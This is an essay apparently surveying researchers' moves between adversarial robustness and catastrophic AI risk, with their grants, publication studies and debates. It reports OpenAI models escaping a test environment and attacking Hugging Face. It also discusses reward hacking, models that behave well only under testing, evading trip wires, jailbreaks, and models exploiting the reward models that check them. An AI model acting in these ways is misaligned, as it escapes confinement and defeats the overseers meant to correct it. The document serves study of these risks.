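The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mądry's old team, Preparedness, while he was away. The reported closure came at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's own models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report along with OpenAI's denial. The company said that the team still existed, with separate leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Neither the newspaper nor OpenAI disputes that senior staff in different teams are now responsible for different dangers. Jain was Mądry's doctoral student at MIT, where they worked together on certified defences against attacks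 that cover part of an image.

A count of researchers who had changed fields would have listed Mądry in early 2024 as having moved completely to catastrophic risk. A count in June 2026 would have listed him as having left AI safety for economics, and by November he was back at OpenAI. The same problem affects any career classified from a single biography page, including those of the other eight authors.

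### Open Philanthropy's robustness grants

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about catastrophic AI risk and since renamed Coefficient Giving, began a series of grants for academic work on robustness through its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. It was already funding Mądry's research two years before he joined OpenAI. In most of the grant announcements, it described the research as work on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

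The amounts below come mostly from Open Philanthropy's announcements. Robin Jia's comes from *University of Southern California*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money. The only source for Shibani Santurkar's is Longterm Wiki's *Grant* (2026), a third-party database. It marks her grant as confirmed, but it based this on an automatic check that matched her grant to Tsipras's, which has the same university, amount and month. She probably received the money, since the database reproduces an announcement that names her, but the total excludes her grant.

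| Researcher | University | Amount | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Ludwig Schmidt | University of Washington | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Aditi Raghunathan (later grant) | Carnegie Mellon | $343,235 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
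| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | University of Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie (later grant) | UC Santa Cruz | $114,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| **Total confirmed** | | **$3,928,027** | |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 (not in the total) | Longterm Wiki |

The total leaves out earlier support that Raghunathan and Xie both received in 2021, so the true figure is higher. Adding Santurkar's grant would bring the total to about $4.26 million.

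Most of these grants could pay for a student or two but were hardly large enough to make an established professor change subject. Kolter and Wagner each received $110,000 a year for three years, and Xie's $114,000 was for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. Mądry's grant, at about $477,000 a year, could support a good part of a research group. If the money influenced any careers, they were most likely those of students and researchers just starting out. Open Philanthropy described the grants for Schmidt, Tsipras, Jia and Santurkar as support for early-career research.

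Open Philanthropy chose researchers who were already good at robustness work, and their interest in it plainly came before the money. Wagner had been attacking defences with Carlini for years. Mądry, Schmidt and Tsipras wrote the 2017 work on adversarial training with two others, and Kolter was publishing on certified defences soon afterwards.

It is harder to say whether the money came before their interest in catastrophic risk. Mądry and Kolter took up prominent safety posts at OpenAI two and three years after the first grants, so the grants could have influenced them. But language models also improved rapidly in that period, and Kolter has said that loss of control long seemed very hypothetical to him. Mądry was still describing his research in terms of robustness and deployability in March 2023. University staff reviewed several of the announcements before publication, so they at least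 accepted the funder's phrase about AI safety. But a professor can take money for work he already wants to do without sharing the funder's reasons.

Open Philanthropy's later grants also paid for robustness research and did not require a change of topic. Raghunathan's later grant was again for work on adversarial examples, and Xie's second grant was again for adversarial robustness. Carlini is a partial comparison, because he moved towards catastrophic risk from a salaried job at Google, without one of these grants. A proper test would compare the recipients with similar researchers whom Open Philanthropy considered and turned down, but the announcements cover only the recipients.

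At least four of the nine people in the table later had some role at OpenAI: Mądry, Kolter, Tsipras and Santurkar, who also appears in the author list for o1's system card. Their decisions weren't all independent, since Tsipras and Santurkar had both studied with Mądry and written papers with him. The pattern looks more like part of one laboratory following its professor, or being hired for the same skills, than the effect of a grant programme. Raghunathan went from Stanford to a professorship at Carnegie Mellon and kept working on robustness.

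Catherine Olsson, who investigated the funder's grants to Mądry, Wagner, Kolter and Tsipras, was also a speaker at a 2021 workshop on security in machine learning. ICLR 2021 SecML Workshop's *Speakers* lists her alongside Mądry, Wagner, Kolter and Raghunathan. She had worked on adversarial examples herself.

### From catastrophic risk to robustness

In 2018 Olsson was at Google Brain, where she co-wrote *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* with Tom Brown, Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Paul Christiano and Goodfellow. Carlini and Goodfellow were among the leading researchers on adversarial attacks. Christiano was at OpenAI and worked on alignment because of his fears about future systems.

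Christiano explained the connection between robustness and catastrophic risk in a February 2018 essay, *Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance*. Ordinary training makes a model good on average, but a powerful system that almost always behaves well could still do something catastrophic on a rare input. He discussed three ways to deal with this. The first was adversarial training, a method he borrowed from robustness researchers, few of whom had this purpose in mind.

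The joint project proposed a contest with much looser rules than the usual ones. Instead of slightly altering a given photograph, the attacker could submit any image at all, provided that people agreed about what was in it. The task was about as easy as the authors could make it, which was to tell a bird from a bicycle. If *U* is the set of all images that people unambiguously label as one or the other, the attacker wins by finding a single image

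$$x \in U \quad \text{such that the model confidently gives } x \text{ the wrong label.}$$

The attacker could rotate a photograph, paint over it or take a new one from a strange angle. The defender's model could abstain when it was unsure, but a single confident mistake broke the defence. The model also had to classify ordinary images well, so the defender could not win with a model that always abstained.

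The contest removed the artificial limit on pixel changes, as security researchers wanted. It also suited Christiano's purposes, because it required no serious errors at all instead of measuring an average score, and because the option to abstain resembled an AI system that stops and asks a person. The resemblance is limited because people can easily check whether a picture shows a bicycle but may be unable to check whether a highly capable system's plan is safe.

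"Unrestricted Adversarial Examples", the 2018 paper that proposed a contest on telling birds from bicycles, had six authors, whose later careers show how much the two groups mixed. Three of them went to Anthropic. Brown helped to found the company in 2021, Olsson joined after working at Open Philanthropy, and Carlini followed in 2025. Christiano led safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute and has since joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. The foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. Kolter had joined the same board in 2024.

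Adam Gleave moved between the two fields in the same direction as Christiano and stayed longer. He did his doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell set up to work on keeping advanced AI under human control. In 2019 he and his colleagues trained agents to win simulated games by moving in ways that confused their opponents, rather than by playing well. He later co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that has made robustness one of its main subjects. One of its reasons is the argument that developers will use AI models to train and supervise other models, and that these helper models can themselves be attacked.

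Moves from catastrophic risk to robustness are easier to miss than moves like Carlini's in the other direction. Someone who already worries about extinction and starts attacking classifiers has no need to announce a change of mind, and their papers may look just like other robustness papers. Counting the people who leave robustness for catastrophic risk would miss both Gleave and Christiano.

### Companies, universities, governments and nonprofits

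Employers differ in how much control they give these researchers over what they study. Companies can offer access to a model before its release, but they can also reassign people. OpenAI put Mądry in charge of catastrophic risk, then moved him to reasoning within about a year. At a university, Papernot could add a national safety role to his existing research and give up very little. Kolter has a say over OpenAI's releases but is still a professor, so his main job doesn't depend on the company.

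Governments now also employ people with these skills. Britain's AI Security Institute has a team that tries to break the safeguards on companies' models, sometimes before the public can use them. This is close to what robustness researchers already do, with a known target and an attack that either works or doesn't. Papernot's Canadian post is different, since he helps direct research and is still a professor. Government staff usually have to work with whatever access a company agrees to provide.

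Nonprofits are the freest to criticise, though they have the least access. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, also came from robustness research. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he built standard tests of how image classifiers cope with blur, noise and snow, and collected unaltered photographs that classifiers mislabel. In November 2026 his centre organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the complaint was that the company warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected to its decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

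Hendrycks and Carlini have a similar background and both take catastrophic risk seriously, but they view the companies differently. Carlini joined Anthropic because he thought he could do more about a model before its release than after. The statement was a complaint about the racing itself. A good safety researcher inside the company does not stop the racing and might even make it easier to defend. Carlini has said he would leave if he came to believe the harm outweighed the good, so he and the statement's organisers disagree partly about when that point is reached.

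## Publication studies and fieldwork on the research communities

Nine authors are too few to show how often robustness researchers take up catastrophic risk. Several groups have studied AI safety research on a larger scale by counting papers, mapping who writes with whom, or examining how the community works. Most of them focused instead on the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which is research on harms such as discrimination and surveillance, mostly from systems already in use. These studies usually count both robustness and catastrophic risk as safety, so they may miss a researcher's move from one to the other.

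### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They kept those that matched at least one of 216 keywords and that a language model then judged to be mainly about safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Their map of collaborations covers the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers.

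Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people in the same group. Suppose five safety researchers and five ethics researchers form ten pairs of co-authors, eight of them within a group. Homophily is then 80%. Random pairing would give about 44%, because 20 of the 45 possible pairs are within a group. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1%. They also shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors a thousand times, and the real figure was well above the shuffled results.

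The labelling creates some of this separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled papers by their keywords and authors by their papers, so co-authors' labels are based partly on the same papers. An author counts as purely safety only if all their papers matched safety keywords alone, and the same rule applies to ethics. A purely safety author and a purely ethics author could never have written a paper together, because it would have had to match only safety keywords and only ethics keywords. The 17% of links that cross the divide must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller don't explain which side they put these authors on. Shuffling the labels doesn't solve the problem, because it also breaks the connection between co-authors' labels. The 83.1% figure is probably too high as a measure of whom researchers choose to work with.

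Roytburg and Miller also write in their summary that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors. They looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher. The best-connected 5% of authors appeared on 88.1% of these chains, but the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. A few prolific people connect this network however it is divided, so the result is weak evidence of a particular shortage of people who work in both fields.

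The distances between researchers also show a smaller gap than the headline figure suggests. A chain of at most five links joined 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers and 16.9% of pairs with one of each. By this measure, ethics researchers were slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other. If the labels were shuffled, 21.5% of mixed pairs would be joined this closely, so some separation remains. At seven links, the difference between mixed pairs and pairs within a group was no longer statistically significant.

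### Robustness and privacy in the keyword lists

Roytburg and Miller's published keywords include no term for adversarial examples, data poisoning, backdoors, membership inference or model stealing. A robustness paper on one of these topics could enter their collection only through a broader term.

| Topic | Closest keywords | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | "AI robustness", "adversarial testing" | Safety |
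| Jailbreaks | "jailbreaking", "red teaming" | Safety |
| Membership inference | "data privacy", "algorithmic privacy" | Ethics |
| Model stealing | "intellectual property" | Ethics |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | None | Neither |
| Human extinction | "existential risk" | Safety |

The lists put part of the robustness agenda under safety, along with extinction, and the rest under ethics. A researcher who published on both adversarial examples and membership inference could therefore look like a rare link between safety and ethics, even though all of that work was on attacks on models. Someone who moved from adversarial examples to deceptive AI would be counted as staying in safety.

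Roytburg and Miller probably also missed a good deal of robustness research. They told the language model to reject papers about "traditional cybersecurity threats", and they didn't include the main computer security conferences, where many researchers publish attacks on models. Only one of their twelve venues, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, specialises in model security, and it supplied 112 of the 6,442 papers. So their figures can't show how separate the robustness and catastrophic-risk agendas are.

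### Robustness as part of AI safety

In a 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh looked at the contents of safety papers rather than their authors. They found 2,783 candidates through database searches and by following references from eleven influential papers, then narrowed these to 383. They mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts and found four clusters: people and society, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), ordinary classification, and adversarial attacks and defences.

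Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh took the separate cluster of papers on adversarial attacks as a sign of how important this work is. The cluster also shows that these papers have a vocabulary of their own, which could mean that researchers who study attacks have little to do with other safety researchers. When Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted all the papers by the risk they addressed, adversarial attacks were the sixth largest of eight categories. The largest was noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data. The smallest was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about AI as a threat to human existence.

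They cite this variety to argue against defining AI safety by existential risk. They think such a definition could exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt predictions of existential risk against safety measures in general. They still consider existential risk a significant subject for research.

The review supports this argument less than it seems to, because its search terms already assumed a broad definition of AI safety. A paper had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so the search was bound to find robustness research. The reviewers also required each paper to give the need for safe AI as a motive, so many robustness researchers at least described their work this way. But counting papers can't settle what a field ought to be called. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?*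 that an even broader definition, which includes any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations tend to talk.

Whether a researcher has moved into AI safety can depend on how the field is defined. Under the broad definition, Carlini was already a safety researcher when he was altering images of cats so that classifiers labeled them guacamole, and he has only changed topic since. If safety means preventing catastrophe, he entered the field within the past few years.

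The review's search closed on 1 November 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. Peer review takes months, so the collection could include only a little research on jailbreaks or chatbot behaviour. The review therefore describes the field roughly as it was before Kolter joined OpenAI's board and Carlini left Google.

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) extended the collection to July 2025. They kept the 383 papers and added 1,397 from individual researchers and 35 organisations, including Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They compared these with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Robustness was still the most common kind of method in the safety papers.

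This is better evidence than the first review, because the new papers include many from groups that exist to prevent catastrophe. But the robustness category also covers outlier detection and coping with unfamiliar data, where there may be no attacker. One of the two authors labelled all the papers from their titles and abstracts, which often omit the reason for the research. Papers on adversarial training, for example, look much the same whether the researchers were worried about fraud or extinction.

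The follow-up also gives some evidence that the fields are converging. Safety abstracts have become more similar to ethics abstracts over the years, and recent ethics papers discuss jailbreaks and data poisoning. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that some of the similarity may come from researchers using the same AI writing tools.

### The share of research on safety

None of these studies shows whether safety research is growing faster than the rest of AI research. Roytburg and Miller counted 510 safety and ethics papers from 2020 and 1,871 from 2024, but the conferences were growing too. Over the whole period, the two fields made up about 6% of the papers at the twelve conferences.

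Carlini's rough count for the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling gives a higher share, with safety at 10% to 20% of papers. The upper figure includes papers only loosely connected to safety. His breakdown for 2024 was about the same. He didn't publish a list of the papers he counted, so nobody can check the figures, and two years are too few to show a trend. But if he is roughly right, researchers at this conference were not moving to safety in large numbers while he was changing his own work.

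### How the safety community judges knowledge

Counts of conference papers miss much of the research on catastrophic risk, because many of the researchers built their own institutions outside universities. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, this let them escape academia's baggage but perhaps also made them lose some of its strengths.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied these institutions directly. They describe an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its main ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future. Ahmed and colleagues looked at four places where the community forms and spreads its beliefs:

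- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the AI safety community's influences on its members reinforce one another. They give the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the community's forums, and chooses a career in AI because of what people there say about doing good. The student builds language models at work and spends evenings on the forums reading papers about making them safer. The same community has shaped the student's values, choice of job and sense of which research is good. Ahmed and colleagues think that outsiders need to understand this mixture of moral conviction and factual claims to judge the claims properly, especially now that policymakers listen to the community.

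Carlini and Kolter came to catastrophic risk from established careers in robustness, where they had already learned what counts as a good result. Ahmed and colleagues described one community in depth without comparing it with others, so their study can't show whether people like Carlini changed its standards or adopted them. The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors argued that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish. Members of the community might describe the same habits more favourably, though the critical setting doesn't make the observations wrong.

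Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, responds to Ahmed and colleagues' study, which he reads as showing a close-knit community that relies heavily on trust and reputation and so risks everyone thinking alike. He proposes eight duties that would let outsiders check the community's claims. For example, anyone who makes a major safety claim would have to arrange for at least one independent team to try to break it. He admits that a company that adopted these duties alone would take on burdens that its competitors avoided, so he wants conferences and funders to impose them on everyone.

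Much of what Navaie asks for is familiar from robustness research, especially testing for the worst case rather than the average. To see how often safety researchers do this, he examined ten alignment papers. All four on robustness or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) reported worst-case or adversarial tests. None of the other six did, although they covered two major parts of the field, training models on human feedback and studying their inner workings. This fits the idea that robustness researchers have a habit that other safety researchers could use. But the sample included only one robustness paper, Navaie did all the scoring himself, and people who write about attacks almost have to test them. He is preparing a larger study with at least thirty papers and a second scorer.

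None of the ten papers cited an independent check of its main claim. Navaie calculates that, with so few papers, the true rate could be as high as 28%. His method also misses checks published after the paper itself. For example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reported breaking other people's defences in a later paper, which the original papers could not have cited. In a separate review of eight papers, Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group. But in his table, the robustness paper, Mądry's on adversarial training, scored one point out of two, and only the red-teaming group scored zero.

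### Following individual researchers

No published study appears to follow individual researchers as they move between robustness and catastrophic risk, and there seems to be no field-wide survey of what safety researchers originally trained in. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the existing research on the safety community as incomplete. A second project by Ahmed's group, on the everyday work of alignment researchers, was still in progress when CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, announced her talk about it.

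Some of the material for such a study already exists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have released their labelled papers, and the 2026 conference version of Roytburg and Miller links to their data and code. A researcher could start with everyone who published at least two papers on attacks or defences between 2014 and 2019, counting papers at security conferences, and then trace all their later work, including preprints, company reports and forum posts.

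The labels would need to separate the method from the harm it is meant to prevent. Two people would read each paper in full and record the type of attack, whether there is a human attacker, and whether the authors give catastrophe as a reason for the work. The study could then measure what share of each researcher's papers each year were about catastrophic risk. Dated records of jobs and grants would show whether a change of topic came before or after a change of employer or funder.

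Language models changed all of AI research in these years, so the study would also need a comparison group, such as people who began publishing on ordinary image recognition at the same time. If they took up catastrophic risk just as often, a background in robustness would not explain the moves. A second group of people who started in alignment would show how many moved the other way, as Gleave and Christiano did. Papers would still reveal little about motives, so the study would also need interviews with a random sample from each group, including people who considered moving but stayed.

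## Arguments over whether robustness matters for catastrophic risk

Career records and paper counts can show that researchers moved between the two agendas, but whether the move made sense depends on whether studying attacks helps prevent a catastrophe. Some researchers argue that adversarial examples are a small, measurable case of a larger problem. Others argue that attackers uncover failures that would eventually happen by chance, or that advanced models will exploit weaknesses in the models that train and check them. Carlini, who makes the argument about chance, also warns safety researchers that they could get stuck the way his own field did.

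### Adversarial examples as a test bed

The oldest argument that robustness matters for catastrophic risk starts from the fear that an advanced AI system could cause a catastrophe by doing something its designers did not intend. Image classifiers already do unintended things when someone alters a few pixels, and researchers can measure how often. Proponents conclude that what researchers learn from fixing classifiers should help with more dangerous systems, and most of the dispute is about whether it would.

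Amodei, Olah, Christiano and three colleagues gave an early, cautious version of the argument in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They wanted to discuss accidents without relying on superintelligence scenarios, because they thought such scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative. They instead proposed five problems that researchers could already experiment on. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot, which might close its eyes if it were rewarded for seeing no mess. They called this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the designer's purpose.

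Amodei and colleagues discussed adversarial examples as one cause of reward hacking. A robot's reward for something as abstract as a tidy office may have to come from a neural network, and the robot might find a situation that the network wrongly scores as excellent. They suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy, but they called adversarial examples "just one manifestation of reward hacking". They listed attacks by people separately, under security, among the related problems near the end of the paper.

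Eight months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), by Goodfellow, Papernot and others, put the case more strongly. It described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term. It said that even simple agents already misbehaved, although people usually think of AI safety as the problem of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. For example, changes too subtle for a person to see could make a program playing the video game Pong move its paddle down instead of up. The post was also a way to recruit, and ended by inviting readers to work on the problem at OpenAI.

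By 2021 robustness was much more prominent. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) made it the first of four main problems, along with monitoring (including finding backdoors), alignment, and "systemic safety" (including using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks). They defined the field as having an "emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Four years later, Carlini wrote that he had once considered half of his current work science fiction. A joint paper doesn't show what each author believed, but he evidently knew the case for working on long-term risks well before he changed his own research.

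Hendrycks and colleagues also argued that safety methods need time as well as expert review. Their example was Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof of the four colour theorem, which passed peer review and stood for years before anyone found the flaw. This argument favours an old, heavily studied test bed such as robustness, where researchers have had years to see which defences last and have learned how convincing a bad one can look when it is new.

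### The objection that real attackers do something easier

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that most work on defences had little to do with security. Goodfellow was one of the five authors, although his earlier work had helped popularise the small-perturbation problem. In well over fifty papers, the attacker received a random input and could change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would face this restriction, and compared it with other limits an attacker might face.

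| What the attacker may submit | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that would seem normal to a bystander | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch for suspicious behaviour |
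| Any input that still does a particular job | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still runs |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Researchers often justified their work on robustness with the example of an altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which needs no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so carmakers have to cope with missing signs anyway. Many defences also made a classifier worse on unaltered images, so an attacker who kept submitting those would succeed more often against the defended model than against the original.

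The test-bed argument can withstand much of this criticism, because a test bed does not need a plausible attacker. But Gilmer and colleagues also had evidence against generalizing from classifiers to other systems. Goodfellow and his co-authors had intended small perturbations as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. The best solutions came from training directly on the toy measure, and they did not carry over.

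To illustrate this, Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten digits from Mądry's group, which nobody had yet broken with the kind of attack it was designed to resist. When they left each digit alone but changed the background without limit, the defended model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across the image at a random angle, using no knowledge of the model, and typically needed only about six tries to fool it. People could still read the digits easily.

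The paper records that Goodfellow disagreed with some of his co-authors' conclusions. He thought research on small perturbations could be useful basic science if it revealed how neural networks work, and might matter for security later. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 essay, develops a similar reply. If a classifier seems to recognise birds but labels many obvious non-birds as birds, it has learned something other than what its designers wanted. That is worrying even if nobody attacks it, because a powerful system might search through unusual situations and act on the ones that score highest by its faulty measure of "good".

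The essay cites an experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier only on altered images whose labels looked wrong to people. For example, they might alter a photograph of a bird until a model classified it as a bicycle, then label it "bicycle". The new classifier still did well on ordinary photographs, so the patterns added to the images, which people don't notice, were real clues that models use to identify what a picture shows.

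Researchers already disagreed in 2018 about whether training could remove such patterns. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that ordinary training would always leave "weird squiggles" that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. He still wished Goodfellow well, and said he would recommend giving him $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it productively. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work given a large enough model and enough data.

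*Ironing Out the Squiggles* finds some support for Christiano in a later experiment by Gaziv and colleagues. They trained classifiers to resist small changes to pictures, then searched for somewhat larger changes that still fooled them. These larger changes also affected the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The more robust classifiers apparently relied on features closer to the ones people use.

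A reader of the essay replied that adversarial training requires someone to specify which attacks are possible and what the right answers are. Researchers can assume that a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody has a similar rule for deciding whether an unfamiliar plan by a superintelligent system is good, and Gaziv's result suggests that human judgement also has weak points. Researchers have learned a lot from the test bed about how trained models fail, but they have so far found few fixes that work outside it.

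### How safety and security treat an adversary

Part of the disagreement comes from judging the same work by two standards. Gilmer and colleagues assessed it as security research, whereas in the test-bed argument it counts as safety research. Qi, Huang, Dawn Song and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Safety work is meant to stop a system from harming the world, while security work is meant to protect the system from people who want to damage or exploit it. In the nuclear industry, for example, safety staff try to prevent accidents and security staff try to stop saboteurs.

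Safety engineers usually assume that dangerous situations arise at a fairly steady rate, which they estimate and try to lower, whereas security engineers assume that someone is choosing the situation. A fault that happens by accident once in a million times can happen every time if an attacker controls what triggers it. Safety researchers therefore tend to minimise the average loss, and security researchers the largest loss an attacker can cause. Halving the number of accidents is a safety improvement, but a single attack that reliably gets past a defence can discredit it.

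Qi and colleagues apply a security perspective to jailbreaks. Critics of jailbreak research say that a chatbot's bomb-making instructions are too naive and impractical to help anyone, so a jailbreak does little harm. For Qi and colleagues, the refusal is a protection that the developer meant to work, and an attacker has broken it. Studying such failures now prepares developers for models whose answers would be dangerous. This resembles the test-bed argument, but it assumes a more realistic attacker than the one Gilmer and colleagues criticised.

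The division has also influenced funding. The US National Science Foundation excluded work on defending against adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for such work under a separate programme. Developers could also neglect one side. Qi and colleagues counted 299 uses of "safety" and five of "security" in Touvron and colleagues' 2023 technical report on a language model.

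Misalignment fits neither tradition well, because the aim is to protect the world from the system, but the system may also be the adversary. Qi and colleagues list loss of control as a safety problem, and researchers have mostly studied safety problems without assuming an adversary. A model's average failure rate is reasonable to measure if its failures are accidents, but a low measured rate may mean very little if the model can hide them.

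### The worst-case argument

Carlini proposes using security methods to find accidental safety failures. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk he gave to alignment researchers in about 2024, he said that he was not worried only about attackers, but that imagining one is a good way to estimate how badly a system could behave. He argued that if someone trying to make a model deceive its users cannot do it, the model will not start deceiving them by chance, because the attacker could have produced any failure that chance could.

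The argument matters most for rare failures in systems that people use very often. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every ten million uses, and people use it a billion times a day:

$$10^{9} \times 10^{-7} = 100 \text{ failures a day}$$

Ordinary testing would probably miss this. A developer who tried a million typical inputs would have about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, since (1 − 10<sup>−7</sup>)<sup>1,000,000</sup> is about 0.905. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the developer would need about 30 million tests. Someone who deliberately searches for the failure might find it much sooner.

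The reasoning is valid if the attacker can try everything that might happen by chance. Let *D* be the set of situations that could arise in ordinary use, and *A* the set that the attacker can try. Then

$$D \subseteq A \;\text{ and no } x \in A \text{ causes the failure} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{no } x \in D \text{ causes it.}$$

The usual small-perturbation attacker does not meet this condition. Fog, a fallen sign or a scratched lens changes an image by much more than the 8/255 per pixel this attacker is usually allowed. The digit classifier from Mądry's group, for example, withstood a determined attacker limited to small changes but failed when a random line crossed the picture.

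The attacker's search can also miss failures within its reach. OpenAI's 2017 post describes a faulty defence called gradient masking. Suppose a classifier stops reporting "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the picture now has no visible effect on the output, so an attacker who relies on the gradient no longer knows how to change the picture. But the classifier still misclassifies every picture it misclassified before. An accident could still produce one of those pictures after the attacker has given up, because accidents don't depend on the gradient.

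For these reasons, a failed attack is good evidence of robustness only if the search was broad and skilful. A successful attack is weaker evidence about accidents than it may seem. Gilmer and colleagues describe a synthetic problem on which an attacker could reliably find errors even though the model got fewer than one in a hundred million random inputs wrong. At a billion uses a day, that would mean fewer than ten errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is used for, such as sorting photographs or controlling a power grid.

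Defending against the attacker can also cost accuracy in normal use. If attackers supply a share *p* of the inputs, and a model has accuracy *c* on normal inputs and *r* on attacked ones, its overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,c + p\,r.$$

One defence that Gilmer and colleagues discuss is better than no defence only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. This calculation counts every error equally, which is reasonable for photographs. But if one attack could help someone start a pandemic, a defence could be worthwhile even if attackers were much rarer. Researchers who worry about catastrophe therefore have a better reason to study the worst case than most makers of image classifiers do.

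Hendrycks and colleagues suggested in 2021 that preparing for attackers might also reduce accidents, and there is some evidence that it does. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Hendrycks and Dietterich, in which a defence that attackers had already bypassed still made a classifier considerably better at handling common kinds of image corruption. A defence that fails to stop attackers can therefore still be a useful safety measure.

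The worst-case argument is least reliable for a model that behaves differently when someone is testing it. Unlike an image classifier, a more capable model might notice a test and behave well until it is over, so the tester could try every prompt and still see nothing wrong. Carlini's attacker, who tries to make the model fail, would then face a model that was trying not to fail during the test. Amodei and colleagues raised the possibility of such behavior in 2016. They proposed trip wires, deliberate weaknesses that a well-behaved agent would leave alone, so that exploiting one would alert the developer. But they warned that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and do harm in less obvious ways.

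### Models that train and check other models

FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a threat in which the attacker is another model or the training process itself. People cannot check everything an advanced model does, so developers use other models, which the essay calls helpers, to train or check it. The helpers have weaknesses, as every machine learning system for a non-trivial task seems to. Training pushes the main model towards whatever the helpers score highly, including behaviour that only looks good because it exploits one of those weaknesses. The main model could therefore end up misaligned without the helpers detecting a problem.

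The most common helper is a reward model, which learns from people's ratings to predict how much they would like an answer. Developers then train the main model to get high scores from it. If *R*(*y*) is the reward model's score for an answer *y*, and *H*(*y*) is the score people would give after careful thought, training searches for

$$\max_{y} R(y) \quad \text{when the developer wants} \quad \max_{y} H(y).$$

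An answer with a high *R* and a low *H* is an adversarial example against the helper. The main model can find one without being clever or malicious, because the training process does the searching. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers commonly penalise the main model for moving too far from where it started. FAR.AI also points to its own attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program, as evidence that greater ability does not remove such weaknesses.

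FAR.AI rated the risk of five ways of using helpers. The ratings are its own judgements, based on how easily the main model could exploit the helper and how much it would gain by doing so.

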